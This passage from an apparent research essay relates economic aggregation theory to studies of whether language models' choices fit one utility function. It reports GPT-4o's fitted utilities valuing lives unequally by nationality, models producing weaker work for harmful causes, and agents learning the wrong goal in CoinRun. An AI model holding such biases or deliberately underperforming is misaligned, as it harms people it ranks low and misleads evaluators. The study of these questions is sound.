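Averaging had the opposite effect on Llama 4. None of its separate sets contained more than five cycles of three principles, and most contained one or none. Its averaged choices contained 11 cycles among the 35 possible groups of three, slightly more than the roughly nine expected from coin tosses. This may be because its choices under the two layouts nearly cancelled out, leaving averages close to one half.

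According to the paper's text, the averaged orders for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate sets. The paper's detailed results confirm this for DeepSeek and Grok, and show the same for Gemini, but GPT-5.2 had exactly its averaged order in the fourth block under both layouts. An exact match is a strict standard when there are 5,040 possible orders, and DeepSeek and Grok each had a set that differed from the average only by swapping two neighbouring principles. Gemini's average is more clearly misleading, because it puts physical care first even though Gemini put it last in two of the six blocks when the sentences were swapped.

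The experiment switched off the models' reasoning and used only the first token, and a model that thinks before answering may choose differently. It excluded Claude because Claude doesn't provide token probabilities. It also relied on human judgments of which principle each sentence violates and how severely. In every block, people had rated the physical care violation as worse than the loyalty violation, so the shared order may reflect how bad the particular sentences were rather than how the models rank the principles. This difference in severity doesn't affect the consistency tests, which only check whether some order fits the seven sentences in a block.

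### Regularity that comes from variety

In economics, adding up choices can create an order that is no illusion, because the total is a real quantity that somebody has to supply. The best-studied example is the law of demand. It holds if, for any two price lists p and q,

(p − q)·(F(p) − F(q)) ≤ 0,

where F is the group's total purchase. In particular, when a single price rises, the group buys no more of that good. A consistent individual can violate this law. A price rise also makes the buyer poorer, and a poorer buyer may want more of a cheap good because it can no longer afford the better alternative.

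Hildenbrand (1983) proved in *On the "Law of Demand"* that a group can obey this law even if its members don't. In the theorem, all members have the same demand function, which satisfies the weak axiom. They differ only in their budgets, which don't depend on prices, and larger budgets are never more common than smaller ones.

To see why this works, let f(w) be the amount of one good that a member with budget w buys at current prices. The effect of a small rise in the good's price has two parts. The substitution effect never increases the purchase. The income effect is −f·f′, because each unit of price increase costs the member f credits, and f′ is the change in its purchase per credit. Since f·f′ is half the derivative of f², the average income effect is

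−½ ∫ ρ(w)·(f²)′ dw,

where ρ(w) is the density of members with budget w. If budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals −½(f(1)² − f(0)²). A member with no credits buys nothing, so f(0) is zero and the average can't be positive. Mongin (2006), in *On the Confirmation of the Law of Demand*, suggests that this simple calculation may have inspired Hildenbrand's whole research programme. Any decreasing density is a mixture of even spreads that start at zero, so the result carries over. When several prices change at once, the same argument works with a weighted sum of the goods in place of f.

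Purchases start at zero, so every fall in f² as budgets grow must follow an equal rise at some smaller budget, where there are at least as many members.

For example, suppose calls to a small model cost 1 credit each. An agent with up to 5 credits spends them all on these calls. An agent with a larger budget of w credits shifts towards a better model and buys only 10 − w small-model calls, so an agent with 8 credits buys 2. If the price rises by 0.01, that agent loses 0.02 credits, and the income effect makes it buy 0.02 more calls. If every agent has 8 credits, the combined income effect may outweigh the substitution effect. If budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 10 credits, the income effects of the richer and poorer agents cancel exactly, leaving only the substitution effect.

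Hildenbrand's theorem is compatible with Kirman and Koch's result that members with the same preferences can produce almost any total demand. Kirman and Koch's groups have only as many members as goods, while the theorem needs a very large population with budgets that go all the way down to zero. Kirman accepted the theorem as an important step but did not accept its assumption about incomes, because real income distributions usually rise to a peak before they fall. Marhuenda (1992), in *Distribution of Income and Aggregation of Demand*, extended the result to some distributions with a peak, provided the rising part is small enough, with the limit depending on how readily members substitute one good for another. Neither the theorem nor this extension helps a developer who gives every agent the same allowance, because both require budgets to vary.

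Hildenbrand later replaced the assumption about incomes with one about purchases, which is roughly that extra income makes the members' purchases more spread out. More precisely, the average income effect has the right sign if the average of f² would increase when every budget rose by the same amount, and likewise for every weighted sum of goods. Researchers can't observe the same household with two incomes at once, so they compare households with slightly different incomes in the same year. This comparison assumes that the richer households behave as the poorer ones would with more money. Mongin notes that a strong version of this assumption would be easy to refute, since age and education also vary with income, but Hildenbrand's version has to hold only locally and on average.

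On this assumption, *Empirical Evidence on the Law of Demand* (Hardle, Hildenbrand and Jerison, 1991) found that British households' average income effects met the condition. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) reports that French and American data are also consistent with increasing dispersion, a closely related condition, and that the French data remain so with 60 categories of goods. Developers can change an agent's allowance and see what it buys, so they don't need to compare rich and poor agents.

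Variety in tastes can have an even stronger effect. Giraud and Quah, in *Heterotic Models of Aggregate Demand*, explain a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont about a group whose members have equal budgets and spending patterns that are rescaled versions of one another. One member might respond to a price of 1 as another responds to a price of 10. If these scale factors vary widely enough, the share of the group's budget spent on each good hardly depends on prices, so the group behaves almost like a single Cobb–Douglas consumer.

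This is because the group's spending on a good is an average over a wide window of effective prices, and a price change only shifts the window. Suppose the scale factors for blocks of tokens are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,024, a range of ten doublings. If the price of a block doubles, the window shifts by a tenth of its length, so the fraction of the group's budget spent on blocks can change by at most 0.1, however erratic the original spending pattern is.

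Kirman found this result remarkable because the members don't have to maximise anything, only stay within their budgets. A crowd of random buyers is an even simpler example of order without rational members. Suppose 900 agents each divide 10 credits at random between blocks and searches on Monday and again on Tuesday, at the prices from an earlier section. About 100 of them will violate the weak axiom. But the group will spend about half its credits on blocks both days, and it would do the same at any other prices. Its total purchases therefore closely fit a Cobb–Douglas utility function that doesn't describe any of the agents.

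Giraud and Quah also discuss an objection to calling Grandmont's result an effect of variety. As the scale factors spread out, most members end up with very large or very small ones. If the original spending pattern levels off at extreme prices, these members spend almost constant fractions of their budgets on each good within the normal range of prices. The total is then orderly because most members are individually orderly. Differences between members can make the total orderly only if, when a price changes, some members increase the fraction they spend on a good while others reduce it. A developer can check which is happening from how individual agents respond to a price change.

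### When every member disagrees with the group's ordering

A utility function can fit a group's total demand perfectly and still rank two situations the opposite way from every member. Kirman credits the first numerical example to a 1984 paper by Michael Jerison, in which two members receive fixed shares of the group's income and have preferences similar to Cobb–Douglas.

In a more dramatic example from Jerison's 1997 paper, two members have equal budgets and buy two goods, which could be blocks and searches. If the price of a block doubles, each member needs 75% more credits to be as well off as before, but a representative agent whose choices always match the group's needs only about 12% more. So if the price doubles and budgets rise by 50%, the representative agent prefers the new situation to the original, while both members prefer the original.

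The gap comes from how we calculate the representative agent's compensation. We raise the price in tiny steps, and after each step we add just enough credits to cover the higher cost of what the group is currently buying. One member can replace blocks with searches and the other wants them in fixed proportions, so they need slightly different amounts of compensation, and equal shares leave one of them a little short. In this example, members buy far fewer blocks as soon as they are even slightly worse off than at the start. The group therefore buys fewer blocks, the next step adds fewer credits, and the members fall further behind and cut back again. By the time the price has doubled, the steps have added only 12%. A member fully compensated at every step would have kept buying blocks and needed 75%.

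Kirman used Jerison's earlier example to argue that economists shouldn't judge policies by a representative agent's preferences. Similarly, a developer who fits a utility function to a group's total use of compute, then uses it to choose between two pricing schemes, could choose the one that is worse for every agent.

Large conflicts of this kind seem to require unusual preferences. In Jerison's 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of the group's income would remove the disagreement. If a group has Cobb–Douglas preferences, divides its spending equally between two goods, and faces a doubling of one price, the compensation it appears to need differs by at most about 6% from what its members need.

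The conflict is also impossible if the group in situation a could have bought its total from situation b with credits left over. At least one member could then have bought what it bought in b for less than its budget in a. That member must be better off in a, so the members can't all prefer b.

### What an averaged ordering can predict

An ordering that no member holds can still predict choices well if the mix of members stays roughly the same. In the two-prompt example, the order A, B, C matches the agent's overall majorities as long as prompt 1 accounts for between 20% and 80% of the questions. A developer whose users write both kinds of prompt can use this order to estimate which option the agent will choose more often. It is less reliable for predicting individual answers, since the agent chooses C over A 60% of the time under prompt 1.

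A company that supplies compute to the 900 random buyers only needs to know their total. It can predict how many blocks they will buy at a new price without knowing anything about any particular agent, provided their budgets don't change and they keep buying the same way.

The forecast may fail if a change affects some members more than others. Kirman describes Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe's stock market model, in which a new margin requirement (a limit on buying shares with borrowed money) restricts only some investors. One representative investor fits the market before the change and another fits it after, but the two have different preferences, so the first gives the wrong prediction. A new spending rule that applies only to research agents could have the same effect on a group of policies.

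Averaged orderings are least useful for judging what a model values or whether it is safe to deploy. An application often uses one fixed prompt format, so its users may get the behaviour in a single row of the table and never the average. Wasson and colleagues recommend checking that a model's choices have a consistent structure before asking whether its values match people's. Researchers who study people often have to pool answers to estimate probabilities, but those who study language models can often read the probabilities for each question and test every condition separately. If they still publish an averaged ordering, they could report how many conditions agree with it on each pair.

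## Do the choices of language models fit one utility function?

A single language model can count as a group. The same network can answer as a helpful assistant or as a senator, and its answers may change with the wording of a question or from one random sample to the next. If each persona, wording or sample is treated as a member, a tester who averages over several of them is applying an aggregation rule.

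A model's personas can differ in their preferences as much as separate people do. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to choose as various American politicians would, and fitted a utility function to each set of choices. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. A claim about a model's utility function therefore has to specify a persona, which in most studies is the default assistant.

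Wording can affect a model's choices even within one persona. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios. In clear cases most models chose the commonsense action, but some models' apparent uncertainty arose only because their answers changed with the phrasing of the question.

The length of the answer can have a similar effect. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred how ten small models rank values such as honesty and privacy, once from short decisions and once from longer answers in which the models had to list their arguments in order of preference. The two rankings correlated only weakly. They also sampled ten long answers to each question from each model. These samples agreed more in models trained as assistants than in versions without that training, and more on everyday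 dilemmas than on public controversies. The order of arguments is a rough measure of preference, though, since a writer may open with whatever is easiest to explain.

### Fitting one function to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used the default persona in their main experiment. They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The set forms 124,750 pairs, so a program selected 8,965, favouring pairs that looked close in utility. Each language model answered each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order. They then fitted a Thurstone model to the answers and tested its predictions on other pairs.

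Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted the preferred option in 92.0% of these new pairs, compared with 50.3% when the same procedure was applied to coin tosses. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the researchers used as a measure of scale (correlation 0.76). Cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin tosses.

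These figures are good evidence of a broad ordering but don't establish a fine one, as the earlier example of nine options in three tiers showed. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into six equal grades and had random but fixed preferences within each grade. A utility function could still predict about 92% of its choices, and only about 0.7% of triples would form a cycle. GPT-4o's ordering may be much finer than this, but testing that would require comparing outcomes that are close in utility.

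Results for newer models are similar. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach. The choices were 99.78% transitive, and a Thurstone model matched 92.79% of them. Many of the comparisons were probably easy, because each teaching principle had one description that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it.

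Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles by comparing the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. In larger models, a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So the network contains information about how it ranks outcomes, although this doesn't prove that the information causes its choices.

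Choices over time fit a single ordering less well. When the researchers offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, its answers fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Jackson and Yariv's groups, which average the preferences of members with different levels of patience, also discount this way. GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from human writing, so the curve is weak evidence that it has patient and impatient parts. But if it applied the same curve anew each month, measuring delays from that month, it would abandon some of its earlier plans.

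### What the averaging hides

Each utility in this study is based on answers averaged over both orders of the two outcomes in a question. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging turns either habit into an even split between the outcomes, and it made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate for many models.

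Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as a way to express indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Their best example is a choice between $3,000 and a car, where GPT-4o always picked option A, whichever item it was. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car. One would expect these choices if GPT-4o valued $3,000 and the car about equally.

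The improvement in fit is weaker evidence for this interpretation, because averaging removes a preference for the letter A whether or not the model is indifferent. Averaging can also create an order that no single layout has, as it did in Wasson and colleagues' study of moral choices.

The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each remained highly correlated with their original values when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question or put it after a long programming task. This is stronger evidence of stability than one good fit. However, two long lists of utilities can be highly correlated even if many neighbouring items swap order, and the researchers did not ask the models to adopt another persona in any of these tests.

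### Moral answers under changing constraints

A different kind of test gives a less favourable result. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the economists' test of purchases to opinions. The survey had five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 combinations of answers, all of which satisfied a linear constraint that worked like a budget and changed from round to round.

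A higher answer to an opinion question isn't always better, unlike a larger quantity of a good. A respondent whose ideal answers to two questions are 4 and 2 doesn't want to raise both as far as possible. Seror therefore allowed negative prices, which let a respondent raise two answers together instead of trading one off against the other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) still tests whether some utility function fits the choices.

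Seror didn't require perfect consistency, because the 100 combinations might not include the one a model would have liked best. A model passed at the 5% level if it was more consistent than 95% of simulated respondents who chose at random from the same lists. Only seven of the 39 models passed, and even those seven violated GARP. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have passed, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result.

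Seror emphasises that every provider had at least one model that passed, but this is weak evidence about any other model from the same provider. Success did not depend much on size either, since the seven models that passed included Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest chatbots available.

Seror's method differs from Mazeika and colleagues' in ways that could explain the poorer result. A model has to weigh five answers at once and pick from a long list, which makes careless choices easy. Seror also estimates that most models' ideal answers lie near the middle of the scale, so many of the combinations may have seemed about equally good. Preferences among such similar options are much harder to express consistently than a preference for avoiding an asteroid impact.

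### Do different models come to want the same things?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities. They represented each model's utilities as a list of numbers and compared every pair of lists. Similarity rose with MMLU scores across model families. They suspect that the cause is overlapping training data.

Part of this trend may come from noise. If a small model answers many questions almost at random, its fitted utilities won't resemble any other model's, whatever its underlying preferences. Models may also have different beliefs about the world, a problem that Mazeika and colleagues mention. A model that treats cancer as already cured may assign little value to news of a cure.

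For an ensemble, convergence would make voting cycles rarer, but the members would also share their bad preferences.

Seror tested more directly whether several models fit one ordering. Seror made 500 artificial datasets, each with about 20 randomly drawn answers from each of the seven models that had passed, and sorted the models in each dataset into types whose combined answers satisfied GARP. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen 1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B shared a type most often, in 48% of the datasets. GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B did so least often, in 24%. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because a small set of answers is easy to fit with one ordering. So even models that are fairly consistent individually often need more than one ordering between them.

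Developers can also train one model to take on the preferences of a group. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger model answer as people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's vote shares. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But a different group of six simulated citizens answered each question, so the majorities may not have formed an ordering.

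### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences remain consistent when an outcome gets slightly better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+ (an improved version of A) to A, it should also prefer A+ to B.

They started from the 510 outcomes they count in the collection behind *Utility Engineering* and kept those with a quality that could vary by degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome to make a ladder of seven. A wildlife ladder, for example, might run from a reserve that nobody patrols to one where a nearly extinct species recovers. People revised some of the ladders, then GPT-5.5 checked whether each ladder's order was clear, and 100 ladders remained.

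Each tested model then compared all seven versions in each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which is monotone if the rate never falls as the outcome improves. With 100 ladders, each model produced 3,000 curves.

| | Monotone curves, reasoning off | Monotone curves, reasoning on | Clear upward trend, reasoning off | Clear upward trend, reasoning on |
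|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Across all 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves were monotone. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share, at 80.1%. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so unclear ladders can't explain most of the non-monotone curves.

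Suppose a model's choices come from a fixed mixture of members, each with a consistent ranking. If the model always prefers A+ to A, every member ranks A+ above A. Each member that prefers A to B must then also prefer A+ to B, so A+ must beat B at least as often as A does. If the model prefers A+ to A only 99% of the time, the win rate against B can be at most one percentage point lower for A+ than for A. A larger drop, beyond sampling error, rules out such a mixture. Perhaps the mixture isn't fixed, and a different persona answers depending on which statements appear in the question.

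A dip doesn't always rule out a single ordering. If A beats B 90% of the time and A+ beats B 80% of the time, the majority choices still fit the order A+, A, B. They form a cycle only if the win rate falls from above 50% to below it. The share of monotone curves doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of dip, and a curve fails if there is even one tiny dip among its seven win rates.

Ajayi and colleagues anticipated this objection and added more lenient measures. The best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates on average, and 77.2% of curves had a statistically clear upward trend. An outcome's place on the ladder also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. They conclude that models respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to keep all seven versions in order.

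A model can score badly on the strict measure but well on a lenient one. The untrained base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest share of monotone curves, only 10.1%, yet the closest monotone curve fitted its win rates better than those of almost any other model. The researchers scored this version from its probabilities instead of repeated answers, so even a tiny dip could make a curve non-monotone.

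The strict measure can also be too generous. A model can pass easily by rejecting all seven versions in favour of the fixed statement, which is consistent but produces a flat curve. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 had the highest share of monotone curves but the lowest share with a clear upward trend, 58.0%. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of monotone curves and reduced the share with a clear trend. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from firmer choices that no longer depend on small improvements.

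This makes it hard to use the test to rank models. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, and suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent. But a model's score also depends on how many of the 30 comparisons are close calls for it. Reasoning didn't always help. It reduced the share of monotone curves for the chatbot version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

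The failures clustered in certain subjects. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species were monotone, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, the shares were 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which would fit the idea of a model as a group. The same pattern could also appear if the comparisons on those subjects were closer.

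### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

The utilities fitted to a model's choices can be disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. Whether this matters for safety depends partly on whether the ranking affects anything besides the model's answers to questions about such trade-offs.

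Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that a model's fitted utilities also predict its answers to open-ended questions. They asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a certain museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. In these tests, though, the model is still stating a preference rather than acting on one.

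Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their preferred outcomes as rewards for ordinary work. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three areas, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a particular group. The utilities predicted held-out choices well, with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

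Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the outcome tied to each.

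Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A very small effect is still possible, especially for grant abstracts, where the preferred side won 53.8% of the time.

The models could have done better work, and the judges could detect the improvement. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the reward fixed and added an appeal to try hard, the entries written with the appeal won 76.8% of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries written when the model was called "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time.

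The promised outcome still had some effect on the models' work. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, so the effect may be a milder form of refusal rather than a sign of a general utility function.

A utility maximiser could behave as these models did if it didn't believe the sponsor was real, or thought that extra effort wouldn't affect who won. Training may also have taught the models to do a task equally well whoever benefits, which is desirable in a translator and compatible with a stable ranking of outcomes. The experiment shows only that such a ranking doesn't noticeably affect the quality of these kinds of work.

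Models' preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about a biased ranking in a model that recommends how to allocate aid than in one that translates documents.

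### Separate goals inside one network

A network could also contain parts that pursue different goals, each with its own ordering. There is much less evidence about such parts than about personas. Kobayashi and colleagues trained robot controllers that resemble them, since each made the same network steer toward a different spot, but these controllers were added from outside the network. Ajayi and colleagues cite research that links personas to stable patterns of internal activity, but a pattern that changes a model's style or opinions is not necessarily a part that chooses between options.

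Some experiments often cited on this question support a different point, that a trained agent can learn the wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) reviews examples. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Another agent learned to go to the corner where cheese had always been, and ignored the cheese once it was elsewhere.

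Each of these agents may have had a single, consistent goal that differed from the intended one. Until the coin moved, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well, so no test on the training levels could have told the two goals apart. Similarly, if two members of a group have always agreed, we can't tell from their past choices which of them would prevail in a disagreement.

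A third agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys even though half were useless. One could describe the agent as two sub-policies, one for keys and one for chests, or as one policy that values both. Its behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

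### Why the same model can pass and fail

Two of these studies tested GPT-5.4 Mini. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, one utility function per subject predicted an average of 94.3% of that subject's held-out choices. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, between a quarter and almost half of GPT-5.4 Mini's curves contained a dip, depending on whether reasoning was enabled. Rewards the model ranked highly didn't reliably improve its work on any of the four tasks.

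These results are compatible. Zhou and Ackerman measured fit on new pairings of outcomes the model had already compared, using the same kind of question. Many of those pairs are far apart in utility, so a rough ranking can predict them. The ladders test stability under small changes to the options, which a rough ranking may not survive. The competition tests influence on behaviour, and even a perfect ranking could fail there if the model doesn't use it when writing.

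The right test therefore depends on what the developer wants to rely on. For a model that scores many similar plans, ladders built from those plans are more informative than a 94% fit on unrelated outcomes. To find out whether a model secretly does worse work for people it ranks low, directly comparing its work for different people is better than either. The test should use the persona and prompt format of the finished product, since a utility function fitted to the default assistant may not describe the same network in another role.
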